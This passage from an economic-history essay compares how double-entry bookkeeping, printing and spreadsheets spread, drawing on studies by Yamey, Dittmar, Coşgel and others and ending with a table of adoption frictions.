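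Whatever Pacioli intended, most people probably learned bookkeeping from other people. Heinrich Lang describes Florentine accounting as practical knowledge that one bookkeeper passed to another, and no early Tuscan manual survives. Lukas Rem, a German merchant's son, rode to Venice before he was fourteen, learned arithmetic in five and a half months and could write up a journal and ledger within three months of starting bookkeeping school. George Watson, a merchant's son from Edinburgh, went to Holland to learn bookkeeping in the seventeenth century, when it was still very rare in Scotland. The lessons were short, but students sometimes had to travel far to find a teacher, much as the first people who wanted to learn the new digits had.

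The time and money needed to learn double entry can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yamey concluded that many more people knew the method than used it. By the late sixteenth century, foreigners in Antwerp could learn it from schoolmasters, in merchants' offices or from several local manuals. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, use should have risen more as teaching spread.

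The Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin took four partners in 1563, and the partnership kept a double-entry journal and ledger in Italian. When it ended in 1565, Plantin dropped the system. He may not have mastered it himself, since one of the partners or a hired bookkeeper had probably written the books. But he had seen two years of the results and did not replace whoever had kept them. With no partners to satisfy, he presumably thought the records weren't worth the trouble.

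The Welsers, another Augsburg merchant house, adopted the Italian system in stages. By 1525 their Antwerp branch used it, while the branches in Nuremberg and Memmingen still kept an older German set of books. The headquarters began to change only in 1554. The firm was moving from goods into finance, and more of its foreign clerks knew only the Italian method, so switching became more useful and trained people became easier to find. That explains why Antwerp went first, but not why the headquarters took almost thirty years longer. Habit may be part of the answer. Another historian whom Denzel quotes thought the Germans did very well with their own methods, which were "quite sufficient".

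Many merchants never switched to double-entry bookkeeping. Yamey argued in 1949 that most merchants were so closely involved in their business that they didn't need elaborate calculations to know the size of their fortunes. Richard Dafforne's seventeenth-century English manual called for a general balance only when the books were full, the merchant stopped trading or he died. In 1964 Yamey added that past profit is a poor guide to the next purchase. A merchant who made 30 on wool last year still has to find out what wool costs now and what it will sell for. The old figure helps only if prices and costs stay the same.

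This is convincing for a merchant with one counting-house, but much less so for a firm with staff abroad. Denzel gives the Fuggers as a counter-example. Anton Fugger's branches often overstated the value of their stock, so he went through the entries and marked them down. From 1546 the firm also drew up a control statement after closing each balance. The Fuggers used their records to pursue Andreas Hyrus, an agent in Spain who had falsified invoices and embezzled money. Denzel leaves open how many other firms used their books this way.

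He also reports that poor bookkeeping helped to bankrupt several south German companies in the sixteenth century, as experts at the time recognised. But we can't tell how much better bookkeeping would have helped without knowing how many surviving firms kept equally poor books. Basu and Waymire propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that firms with double entry survived more often because the need for debits to equal credits made them record the cost of what they sold as well as the price. This explanation may fit modern firms better than the owners in Yamey's sample, who balanced their books too seldom to get timely profit figures.

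### Did double entry make capitalism possible?

The German economist Werner Sombart gave bookkeeping a much larger role. He called double entry "born of the same spirit" as the systems of Galileo and Newton, because it reduced everything in a business to quantities. Frederick Nussbaum spelled out the economic argument in 1933. A medieval trader wanted a living, which is a limited goal. Once his books showed everything he owned as a single sum of capital, and how much that sum had grown, he could pursue profit without limit. On this view, double entry gave merchants the concept of capital, which capitalism needed.

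If Sombart was right, merchants who kept double-entry books should have calculated their profit regularly and acted on it. Yamey found little sign of either. Single entry could also give an owner a profit figure when he wanted one, and Yamey saw the real benefit of double entry as more orderly and complete records. Toms adds that there is no evidence of anyone comparing a firm's total profit with its total capital much before 1800, or even 1850. He thinks accounting changed in response to new kinds of business and ownership. Ryan defends the older historians to some extent, arguing that they were writing about ideas and institutions across a whole society, whereas Yamey studied decisions inside single firms. Even so, owners seldom balanced their ledgers, so keeping them is unlikely to have created a new attitude to profit.

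Sangster does not accept this as proof that double entry was unimportant. In *The Diffusion of Double Entry Bookkeeping before 1800* (2025), he argues that Yamey and his followers looked for profit statements and so missed the method's role in credit. Italian merchant-bankers took it across Europe to the great international fairs, where they cleared debts against each other and where double entry became compulsory alongside bills of exchange. It then spread to Amsterdam and London.

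Account books were private, unlike bills written in the new digits, so a merchant with a simple debt book could deal with a banker who kept a double-entry ledger. The network effect was therefore weak. A few bankers using double entry could support a large credit market while most of their customers never adopted it.

### Partners, shareholders and auditors

People other than the owner had much more use for a profit figure. Partners needed one to divide the gains when they dissolved a firm, so even Italian companies that seldom balanced their books did so at the end of a contract. Seventeenth-century joint-stock companies had many shareholders and no fixed end date. They needed regular balances because they paid dividends while still trading, and Denzel treats them as pioneers of annual accounts.

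In the nineteenth century this need became common. Railways and factories owned expensive equipment that lasted for years, and their shareholders could not check on the business by walking round a warehouse. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required registered companies to give shareholders a balance sheet and appoint auditors. Parliament dropped that general requirement in 1856 and made annual audits compulsory again only in 1900, but lenders, shareholders and tax officials wanted accounts regardless. Factories took longer than trading firms to fit their internal costs into double entry, and Ryan cites research that dates the solution to about 1875.

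By then firms were also copying each other. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie adopted double entry in the late nineteenth century because "all the great firms" used it. Today all but the smallest businesses use it.

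## Why did printing cross Europe in fifty years but take far longer elsewhere?

Anyone who could read a handwritten Bible could read a printed one, whereas merchants had to learn double entry or hire someone who knew it. Printing could therefore spread across Europe as soon as a few hundred workshops took it up. Those workshops already had customers, and few European rulers tried to keep them out altogether. In the Ottoman Empire fewer people could read, and the sultans restricted printing in Arabic script until the 1720s. Historians disagree about which of those obstacles mattered more.

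In October 1454 a man from Mainz took barrels of Gutenberg's Bibles to Frankfurt, where an annual manuscript market had flourished for at least two centuries. By March 1455 a witness had reported that most copies had sold, according to *To Copy, To Impress, To Distribute*, an essay on the start of European printing.

### Three florins for a thousand copies

Long before Gutenberg, people printed cloth with carved wooden blocks and stamped metal into clay and wax, according to UCLA's textbook chapter *The Invention and Spread of Printing*. His workshop's advance was a way of casting metal letters in quantity. In the method that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter into the end of a steel punch, struck the punch into copper to make a mould, and filled the mould with molten metal. Workers set the letters into pages, coated them with an oily ink and squeezed paper against them in a press.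 They could then take the page apart and reuse the letters.

Gutenberg may still have been casting only a few letters at a time in 1456, and other printers may have helped to perfect the process. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the best-known study of how printing spread, cites an analysis of a papal document that Gutenberg printed that year, which contains hundreds of different versions of each letter.

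Setting type was expensive, but a printer paid for it only once per edition. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, describe an Italian press that printed almost 1,000 copies of Plato's dialogues in 1483 and spent 3 florins on setting each 20 pages. A good scribe could charge 1 florin to copy 20 pages once, so typesetting cost as much as three handwritten copies. Each printed copy then needed only paper, ink and press work.

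Real book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In an article for LSE's business blog, Dittmar and Seabold report that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century, which would be a fall of about 70 percent in the first fifty years. After they adjust for changes in content, format, illustration and coloured ink, the rate is 1.7 percent a year, or nearly 60 percent in fifty years. So most of the fall came from cheaper production, and the rest from printers making cheaper kinds of book.

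### Journeymen from Mainz

Type metal was a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony that was hard enough to survive the press and kept its shape as it cooled. Printers kept the recipe and the casting process secret. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart before the heirs could get it. The earliest known published instructions appeared only in 1540, in a metalworking manual by Vannoccio Biringuccio.

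For ninety years, people learned from other printers how to cast type. Almost all the men who opened presses across Europe before 1500 were German, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. Many historians think a war over Mainz in 1461–63 scattered the workers when the shops closed. In their exhibition notes, *Beyond Mainz*, Needham and White find this plausible for the partners who took printing to Subiaco and then Rome, and for Ulrich Zel in Cologne. But Bamberg and Strasbourg had presses well before the war, and a group of early Dutch books, perhaps from Utrecht, has no clear connection with Mainz.

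Secrecy slowed printing less than it might have, because a master needed assistants who understood type, ink and press work, and any of them could leave for a town where he would have no competitor. Guild rules did not cover the new trade. Money was a bigger obstacle. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so a printer usually had to find a backer, and some wandered from town to town looking for one.

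By 1500 printers had worked in about 250 places and produced some 27,000 titles and 17 million copies, according to *Spread of printing*, a page from Germany's national library. Dittmar counts 205 cities, leaving out monasteries and other places that were not cities. These cities were spread over fifteen twentieth-century countries but made up only 11 percent of the 1,811 historic cities there. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press, including the ports of Bordeaux and Marseille. Printing therefore reached most of Europe's countries within fifty years but took much longer to reach most towns.

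Towns without a press could import books, but shipping them was expensive. Transport and insurance for 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Printers often found it cheaper to reprint a popular text locally than to ship copies.

### Did a press make a city grow?

Economists had found no effect of printing in national figures for productivity or income, so Dittmar looked for one in city populations, which historians have estimated for every hundred years. Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had acquired a press before 1500 grew on average about 20 percentage points more than cities that had not. The gap stayed about the same when he allowed for a city's size, university, access to the sea or a river, and political institutions. The same cities had shown no clear advantage in the century before.

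Printers may still have picked cities that were about to grow. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only through who adopts the technology. If printers carried the secret of printing outwards from Mainz, nearby cities were more likely to get a press regardless of their prospects. Any extra growth near Mainz would then be the result of printing.

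He estimates that a city 1,000 kilometres from Mainz was about 14 percentage points less likely to have an early press than a similar city 100 kilometres away, and that it grew about 7 percent less in the sixteenth century. If the difference in presses caused all of the difference in growth, having a press raised a city's growth by roughly 0.07 / 0.14, or 0.5, on the logarithmic scale he uses. With unrounded figures the result is 0.58, which seems to be the source of the study's claim that printing cities grew 60 percent faster. Converted out of logarithms, 0.58 means that a city with a press ended the century nearly 80 percent larger than it would have been without one.

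Dittmar found that distance from Mainz had no significant link with growth before printing, with the presence of a university in 1450 or with a city's size in 1500. He also tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none had a significant effect. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size. The gains were concentrated in ports, where merchants had most use for books on trade and arithmetic, and early printers brought little extra growth elsewhere.

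In *Rethinking “Distance From”*, the economic historian Qiyi Zhao (2023) questions the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument for early printing. Zhao points out that more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries had presses by 1480, so by 1500 most towns could have found a printer much closer than Mainz. Distance may predict early presses only because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities closer to Wittenberg, Martin Luther's base, were more likely to become Protestant. Zhao re-ran Cantoni's analysis, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also looked significant, and being closer to Rome seemed to make a city more likely to turn Protestant.

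Zhao also simulated a country in which adoption depended only on distance from one point. Distance from a different, randomly chosen point looked statistically significant in 94 percent of the trials. That rate is probably too high for real data, since the simulated outcomes contained no noise. Dittmar's use of five alternative cities guards somewhat against this problem, but five is few, and his result for Mainz is only just significant by the usual test.

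The 20-point gap is more reliable than the 60 percent because it doesn't depend on Mainz, but it could still reflect printers choosing cities that were going to grow anyway. Queiró's *Knowledge and Growth* (2018) offers some evidence that printing helped cities grow. It used 5.5 million books from library catalogues to compare each city with itself at other dates, and found that a city's population grew more after periods when it printed more. The link was strongest for books on technology and finance. This doesn't prove cause either, because a city might have printed more when people already expected it to prosper.

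### When a printer died

Almost 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm, and in others the firms often agreed not to compete. To find out whether competition affected what people could read, Dittmar and Seabold collected records of more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600. Simply comparing cities would mislead, since printers were likely to move to places where demand was already rising. Dittmar and Seabold instead looked at what happened after a printer died while still in business, because the timing of his death was mostly chance.

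A printer's death broke up cosy agreements and made room for newcomers. Dittmar (2013) found in an earlier paper, *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, that the dead man's firm, usually run by his widow or heirs, printed much less, but the city as a whole printed more. The two economists report in their article for LSE that book prices fell by 25 percent when one more firm entered a city.

Their main result concerns merchants' manuals, which taught commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and the use of bills of exchange. Where printers of these manuals died, other firms produced more of them, and the city grew faster between 1500 and 1600. Young people there were also more likely to appear later in the standard German biographical dictionary for careers in business or the professions, but not in the Church or the nobility. Deaths of printers who produced other kinds of book had almost no effect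 on growth, which makes it less likely that epidemics explain the result by both killing printers and changing a city's growth.

Records of printers' deaths are incomplete. Outside German-speaking cities, they come from inscriptions in books, which show a death only if the firm survived it. The growth result also holds in the German-speaking cities, where biographical records include firms that closed. Zhao has since argued that printers mostly avoided direct competition by offering different books and trading them widely. That fits poorly with the idea that each city was a separate market, though Dittmar and Seabold also found that falling prices pushed printers towards different products.

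### 1493 and 1729 in Istanbul

Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, about forty years after Gutenberg's Bible. Armenians followed in the 1560s. Both had permission to print as long as they did not use Arabic characters, which Muslims used to write Ottoman Turkish. Sultan Ahmed III did not allow İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner to print in Turkish until 1726, and their first book appeared in 1729.

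The Ottoman decree of 1485 that many histories say threatened printers with death may never have existed. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) traces the story to an article of 1911. In 1916 another scholar objected that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, and nobody has found the decree since. Coşgel and colleagues still think some severe restriction was in force, because Müteferrika had to petition for permission to print and the edict in reply promised that printing would not "again be hidden".

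One explanation for the restriction on printing is that the sultans needed religious approval. A sultan's revenue was his subjects' output multiplied by the share he could collect. Suppose output is 100 and he collects 10 percent, which gives him 10. Printing raises output to 105 but weakens the religious scholars who tell people to obey and pay, so his share falls to 9 percent. He now gets 9.45, so he is better off banning the press even though the country as a whole would gain from printing.

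The scholars' support was worth money. One sixteenth-century chief jurist ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as high as half. The scholars' authority rested on oral teaching, since a student could pass on a text only after reading it aloud and explaining it to his teacher's satisfaction. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars.

In western Europe, kings had depended less on the Church since the late thirteenth century, and universities had long produced books outside its control. A printer in trouble could also move to another state. The Church censored particular books but did not try to ban the technology. The Ottomans adopted firearms within a few decades, which counts against the old claim that they simply disliked new things. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans relaxed the rules on printing once religious leaders had lost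 much of their standing and local notables had become more useful in governing the provinces.

This account fits the order of events, but Coşgel and colleagues mostly infer the sultans' motives from the pattern. Copyists also had reasons to oppose the press. The exclusion of religious books from Müteferrika's licence protected both the scholars' authority and much of the copyists' trade, so it fits either explanation. In Europe, organised scribes did little to hold back printing. Coşgel and colleagues attribute a 20-year delay to the Paris guild, while Dittmar reports that scribes did not resist printing.

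Printing in Arabic script cost more because the letters join and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needed many more pieces of type than for Latin. That can't have been decisive, because presses in Italy and Paris printed Arabic long before 1729, and one in Aleppo was printing Christian books in Arabic from 1706. But a printer with few buyers had to spread the expense over fewer copies. Lithography, which prints from a drawing on stone and needs no type, was later invented in Germany, and Ottoman printers soon took it up.

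Weak demand is the most serious rival explanation. Historians put Ottoman literacy at around 2 or 3 percent even in the early nineteenth century, compared with 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century western Europe. Permission to print made little difference at first. Müteferrika published 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and other printers added only 16 by the end of the century.

Coşgel and colleagues reply that Europeans bought Bibles when few of them could read, and that cheap books would have raised literacy in time. The state also still limited who could print and had scholars check the contents. It lifted the ban on religious subjects in 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses published 278 books, only 60 of them religious. Licensed printers had been allowed to print books on the subjects of the other 218 since 1726, so the ban on religious books can't account for most of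 the earlier shortage. By mid-century the state was ordering schoolbooks and official newspapers. The restrictions best explain why nobody in Istanbul printed in Turkish before the 1720s, and weak demand probably explains much of the slow growth over the next century.

### Woodblocks in East Asia

Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century. Bi Sheng made movable type from clay in the 1040s, and Koreans were casting metal type by 1377, but woodblocks remained the main method in China until the nineteenth century. Lin (2013) stresses that woodblocks and metal type involved very different techniques and economics, although both hugely increased the number of copies.

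A Chinese printer using type needed thousands of different characters, while a block carver needed little more than wood and a knife. Publishers could keep the blocks and print a few more copies as needed, so they had less money tied up in unsold stock. Keeping the older method was often sensible, as it was on small American farms where a mechanical reaper didn't pay.

### Presses and readers

Counts of presses show how quickly producers adopted printing, but not how many people used printed material. Early printers sold mainly to people who already read. Of the books printed before 1500, 72 percent were in Latin, and scholarly and popular books were not both commonly printed in the languages people spoke until the late sixteenth century. People who did not read encountered print by hearing preachers or literate neighbours read pamphlets aloud, or by seeing printed pictures attacking the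 pope.

Printing probably helped to create new readers. In recent work on the book market from 1450 to 1550, Zhao finds that printing encouraged shorter and simpler books, of a kind that had never been worth copying by hand, for poorer and less educated buyers. She suggests that these books mattered more for economic development than cheaper copies of medieval books did.

But people still had to learn to read, which took schooling and time. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, an article on the empire's long-run effects in central and eastern Europe, treats the press as necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy. England had its first press in 1476, but around 1840 about a third of English bridegrooms and half of brides still signed the marriage register with a mark because they could not write their names.

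## Why did spreadsheets reach offices within a few years?

The people who first bought spreadsheets already had the skills to use them. Accountants had long kept figures in rows and columns on ruled paper, and the new programs put the same grid on a screen and did the arithmetic. An accountant could buy one, often without asking the company's computer department, use it alone and save days of work on a single job. Finance staff therefore took up spreadsheets during the 1980s. Other workers followed much more slowly, partly because most of them had no computer at work.

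### Change one number

In a paper table, every cell holds a number. In an electronic spreadsheet, a cell can instead hold a formula that works out its number from other cells. Letters label the columns and numbers label the rows, so B1 is the top cell of the second column. A shopkeeper's budget for one month might look like this:

| Row | Typed in column B | Screen shows | After typing 12,000 in B1 |
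|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 2. Cost of goods | 0.6 × B1 | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| 3. Profit | B1 − B2 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

When the shopkeeper retypes one number, the program changes the other two. Doing this with a pencil and eraser takes a minute. But if the budget covers twelve months and each month's sales are 2 percent above the month before, a new sales figure for January changes all 36 numbers. On paper, someone has to recalculate and check the other 35.

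Because trying different figures took almost no effort, people began to ask questions they would once have left alone. Archie Barrett, who prepared figures for the House Armed Services Committee, told the journalist Steven Levy (1984) that before spreadsheets "you barely had enough time to do the totals". Now he could see at once how ordering more or fewer tanks would change the budget.

Computers produced budget tables well before offices adopted spreadsheets. In 1964 Richard Mattessich, a professor at Berkeley, published budgeting programs for mainframes, the large central machines that companies shared. *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets* (Power, 2000) describes the mainframe programs of the 1960s and 1970s as difficult and slow to use, and managers generally depended on data-processing staff to run them. Fifteen years passed between Mattessich's programs and the first spreadsheet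 for a computer that a single person could own, and spreadsheets spread quickly only after that.

### Three market leaders in thirteen years

Dan Bricklin, a former programmer, had the idea for VisiCalc in a Harvard Business School classroom in 1978. His teachers could not see why a manager would want to make tables on a "toy" computer when accountants and secretaries could make them. He and his friend Bob Frankston wrote the program for the Apple II, and it went on sale on 17 October 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. By 1981 it was selling about 30,000 copies a month. By 1982 it cost $250 and had at least seventeen competitors.

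In January 1983 a new company, Lotus, introduced 1-2-3 at $495. It was easier to use than VisiCalc and added charts and a simple database. By October it was outselling VisiCalc, according to *Major Markets*, a chapter on the software business by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. Lotus took in $53 million in 1983 and $156 million in 1984, and in 1985 it bought Bricklin's company and dropped VisiCalc.

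Microsoft released Excel for the Macintosh in 1985 and for the PC in late 1987. By 1992, Excel had passed 1-2-3 in a magazine's annual reader poll, which reflected both popularity and quality. Excel took about five years after its PC release to overtake 1-2-3, which had itself overtaken VisiCalc in about nine months.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how many people already owned a spreadsheet. VisiCalc sold about 500,000 copies in total, whereas Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheets in 1984. Most buyers in those years were choosing their first spreadsheet and had no old files to give up.

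### Eighteen companies' finance staff

The best study of how spreadsheets spread inside companies is *The Adoption of Spreadsheet Software* (Brancheau and Wetherbe, 1990). It covered more than 500 professionals in 24 business units of 18 large manufacturing and service companies, and combined fieldwork with a historical analysis of when people adopted spreadsheets. Brancheau and Wetherbe included only finance and accounting departments, so that differences between kinds of work would not confuse the results.

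Adoption followed an S-curve. Early adopters were younger and better educated than late ones, paid more attention to the mass media, talked more with other people and were more likely to influence colleagues' opinions. The companies' computer departments played only a minor role, although Brancheau and Wetherbe had expected them to promote the programs. People learned mostly from other people at every stage of the decision to adopt, contrary to what the standard theory of diffusion predicted.

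This looks much like an epidemic model. The choice of departments makes that reading more plausible, because people who all worked with tables of figures could expect broadly similar gains. A rank model is still possible, though. Younger and better-educated staff may have gone first because they found the programs easier to learn.

Attewell argues in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* that firms put off bringing complex business computing in-house until they had the know-how to run it. Lack of know-how was much less of an obstacle with spreadsheets, because users needed no programming experience and could get help from a nearby colleague.

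### Twenty hours or fifteen minutes

Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with forty to fifty clients, mostly small businesses, told Levy that twenty-hour jobs now took him fifteen minutes. If his time was worth $25 an hour, each job saved him about $490. In 1984 a personal computer and a copy of 1-2-3 together cost about $3,500, so they would have paid for themselves by the eighth job. Someone with one such job a year would have needed eight years, so it made more sense to wait for a cheaper computer. Levy mostly interviewed enthusiasts, so typical savings were probably smaller, but even a tenth of Jackson's would have been worth having for someone who did such jobs every week.

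Jackson's clients didn't need a spreadsheet themselves, because they received an ordinary page of figures. An accountant could even keep the tool a secret, unlike a merchant writing bills in the new digits. One accountant finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days and then sent it by courier. The client praised him for working overtime.

The low price also made it easier to bypass the computer department. The chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, wanted information that his experts were struggling to produce. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for a weekend, and on Monday he showed them how he had got the information. The following week they all came to learn VisiCalc. A senior executive could do this more easily than a clerk, but Levy also describes junior analysts producing fifty-page reports with no help from data processing.

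Companies could adopt spreadsheets without reorganising much first. They could keep preparing the same budgets and reports, but one person could do in an afternoon what had taken a week.

### One worker in six

Sales figures and stories about accountants make spreadsheets seem to have spread faster than they did in the workforce as a whole. The US Census Bureau asked workers several times whether they used a computer at work. The NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* reports that about a quarter did in 1984, more than a third in 1989 and nearly half in 1993. In some years the survey also asked what they used it for. The 1993 results are in *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (1997), a table from the US education department's statistics centre (NCES), and later editions continue the series. Multiplying the share of workers who used a computer by the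 share of those users who used spreadsheets gives the proportion of all workers who used a spreadsheet.

| October | Used a computer at work | Of those, used spreadsheets | All workers using spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 45.8% | 36.1% | about 17% |
| 1997 | 49.8% | 40.9% | about 20% |
| 2003 | 56.1% | 64.4%, including databases | about 36%, including databases |

Fourteen years after VisiCalc went on sale, about one American worker in six used a spreadsheet on the job. About 39 percent of executives and managers did, and about 2 percent of service workers. NCES's figures appear to jump between 1997 and 2003, at least partly because the category widened. The survey also counted everyone who used spreadsheets at work, however little they used them.

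At first, the shortage of computers capped spreadsheet use. In 1984 only a quarter of workers used a computer at work, so no more than a quarter could have been using spreadsheets there. A computer cost at least six times as much as a spreadsheet program. The average price that makers received for spreadsheets also fell by more than 80 percent between 1988 and 1997, to about $50.

By 1997, though, nearly 60 percent of people with a computer at work were not using it for spreadsheets. Many of them probably had no tables of figures to prepare. The ceiling of the logistic curve was far below 100 percent for the whole workforce, but probably close to 100 percent in a finance department.

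### Why Excel needed five years

By the late 1980s many offices had years of work stored in 1-2-3 files. Some of it was in macros, small programs inside a spreadsheet that repeat a task such as a monthly report. A company that switched to a program that couldn't run its macros had to rewrite them. Rivals tried to remove this obstacle by imitating 1-2-3, and Lotus sued several of them. In 1990 a federal judge ruled that copyright protected 1-2-3's commands and menus. Lotus also forced Borland, which made a rival called Quattro, to remove a feature that ran 1-2-3 macros.

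Liebowitz and Margolis used the contest between Excel and 1-2-3 to test a popular theory about network effects. Under that theory, a newcomer should gain ground slowly until it reaches some critical share, and then very quickly. They found that Excel's market share rose fairly steadily while that of 1-2-3 fell fairly steadily, with no such turning point. Excel was also the better product by most accounts, since 1-2-3 won only one comparative review in ten years. They concluded that network effects were either unimportant in this market or more complicated than the theory allowed.

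One explanation for the five-year delay in switching from 1-2-3 to Excel is that users were sensibly waiting. Software makers often overtook one another, so a 1-2-3 user who read that Excel was better could expect the next version of 1-2-3 to catch up. People stopped expecting this only after two disappointing versions.

The steady national trend is weaker evidence against network effects than it seems. Even if each company moved all its staff to Excel at once, the total would still rise smoothly if different companies moved in different years. The national curve for hybrid corn hid faster changes in single states in the same way. The move to Windows also helped Excel. For nearly three years after Windows became popular, Excel was the only spreadsheet that ran on it, which meant many users had to change how they worked anyway.

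Excel now benefits from the same reluctance to switch. *Will We Ever Give Up Our Beloved Excel?* (Riley, Church and Schmidt, 2020) found that accountants were slow to adopt more powerful analytical software because of what they thought leaving Excel would cost them.

### Errors without a trial balance

A spreadsheet has no built-in check like the trial balance in double-entry bookkeeping. If the formula for a total leaves out the last few rows, the program still displays a believable number.

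Levy cites an August 1984 *Wall Street Journal* report that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model caused it to lose millions of dollars on an acquisition. The BBC article describes two later errors. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff left several countries out of an influential calculation because they had not extended a formula by five cells. At JP Morgan, a spreadsheet divided a measure of risk by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look half as large as it was and contributed to a loss of $6 billion.

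These cases show how much harm a mistake can do, but not how often people make mistakes, because harmless errors don't make the news. They do suggest that checking did not keep up with calculating. A second person usually handled a paper table that took twenty hours to make, and Jackson had one of his employees check every figure. Someone who produces the same table alone in fifteen minutes can easily skip that step.

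### Clerks and accountants

Spreadsheets took over much of the work of bookkeeping clerks, but accountants found more to do. The radio programme *Planet Money* estimated that the United States had lost 400,000 accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained 600,000 accountant jobs. Its reporter attributed the gain to clients asking accountants more often what would happen if a company hired more staff or cut its prices, once it was cheap to work out (WFAE, 2015).

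Official figures broadly support the pattern, though they cover different years. In Census Bureau counts, the number of accountants and auditors grew by 18 percent in the 1990s, from 1.49 million to 1.76 million, and the number of management analysts nearly doubled, from 285,000 to 556,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, the number of these clerks fell by 11 percent between 2016 and 2025, from 1,730,500 to 1,532,400. In 2016 the bureau had projected a loss of only 1.5 percent over ten years.

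Spreadsheets were not the only cause of these changes. In 1993, 45 percent of people with a computer at work used it for bookkeeping, invoicing or inventory, a larger share than used spreadsheets, and many of them must have had specialised accounting software. The bureau attributes the decline to software in general. The number of accountants has also not grown continuously. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a post-pandemic analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier.

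The program's effect on clerks has also taken far longer than its spread. The bureau expects another 85,600 clerk jobs to disappear by 2035, fifty-six years after VisiCalc went on sale.

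## What set the speed in the four cases, and how much can four cases show?

Numerals and double-entry bookkeeping spread slowly, and they offered little to most of the people who could have used them. Spreadsheets, and printing in western Europe, spread quickly, and they greatly reduced the cost of work that people were already paying for. This is the clearest contrast between the four tools, but four cases are too few to prove that it explains the speeds, and the speeds depend on which dates a historian chooses.

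### Eight frictions

The table rates how big an obstacle each friction was to potential adopters. It doesn't rate the length of the delay, because then every slow tool would automatically get strong ratings. Printing has two columns because it fared differently in western Europe and in Istanbul. The last column covers finance staff only.

| Friction | Numerals | Double entry | Printing, western Europe | Printing in Turkish, Istanbul | Spreadsheet |
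|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Others must adopt it or be able to read it | strong | weak | weak | strong | absent |
| Equipment cost | weak | absent | strong | strong | weak |
| Secrecy | weak | weak | strong | absent | absent |
| Opposition by authorities | weak | absent | weak | strong | absent |
| Gain hard to see | strong | strong | absent | weak | absent |
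| Little gain for most possible adopters | strong | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Hard for one person to adopt alone | weak | absent | strong | strong | absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. The "weak" for secrecy under numerals, for example, rests on thin evidence that southern merchants guarded their methods.

Only the two rows about gain are strong for both slow tools, numerals and bookkeeping, and weak or absent for both fast ones, printing and spreadsheets. If equipment cost had set the speed, printing should have spread more slowly than bookkeeping. A merchant could start double entry with a pen and a blank ledger, yet most didn't. A press cost years of a craftsman's earnings, yet printers took it to most of Europe's countries within fifty years. A network effect slowed the numerals, but bookkeeping spread at least as slowly without much of one.

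Obstacles to adoption seem to matter less when they fall on a few specialists who can serve everyone else. A would-be printer in western Europe had to find training, money, workers and a closely kept recipe for type, but only a few hundred workshops had to do this, and everyone else bought the books. People could also benefit from the new commercial methods without learning them, as English officials did by relying on Italian bankers. When a dispute over bills of exchange came before the Exchequer in 1291, its officials admitted they weren't competent in such matters and appointed Italian merchants to settle it, as Danna describes. Similarly, an accountant's clients in the 1980s could benefit from spreadsheets without learning to use them.

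Official opposition was a strong friction only in Istanbul, where a sultan could refuse permission to print in Turkish. Few people there could read, so at least two strong frictions were present at once, and the table can't show how much each one slowed printing.

With so few cases, it is also easy to find a pattern by luck. Suppose each friction is equally likely to be present or absent in each tool, regardless of how fast the tool spread. The chance that a friction is present in both slow tools and absent from both fast ones is then 1 in 16. With eight independent frictions, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40 percent. The two rows that fit here are closely related, so they count for little more than one. Anyone filling in the table also already knows which tools were slow, which could bias the entries.

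### Skills that people already had

The spreadsheet spread quickly partly because of skills its buyers already had, whereas Florentine boys in the fourteenth century had to spend about two years at school learning to calculate.

Clerks who could move counters without being able to read had to become literate before they could calculate in writing. Merchants became literate in the thirteenth century, when they began to run their business by letter through agents abroad. As early as 1201, a professor in Bologna noticed that they were constantly writing to each other in bad Latin or their own dialects.

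Practical arithmetic then prepared the way for bookkeeping. Danna calls it the premise of bookkeeping, since nobody can keep accounts without it and its manuals spread earlier. He counted 1,280 arithmetic texts, while the fullest modern edition of early bookkeeping manuals contains only 31. That edition is not a complete count, so the real gap was probably smaller. Some early double-entry firms still wrote their amounts in Roman numerals, so bookkeepers needed arithmetic more than they needed the new digits.

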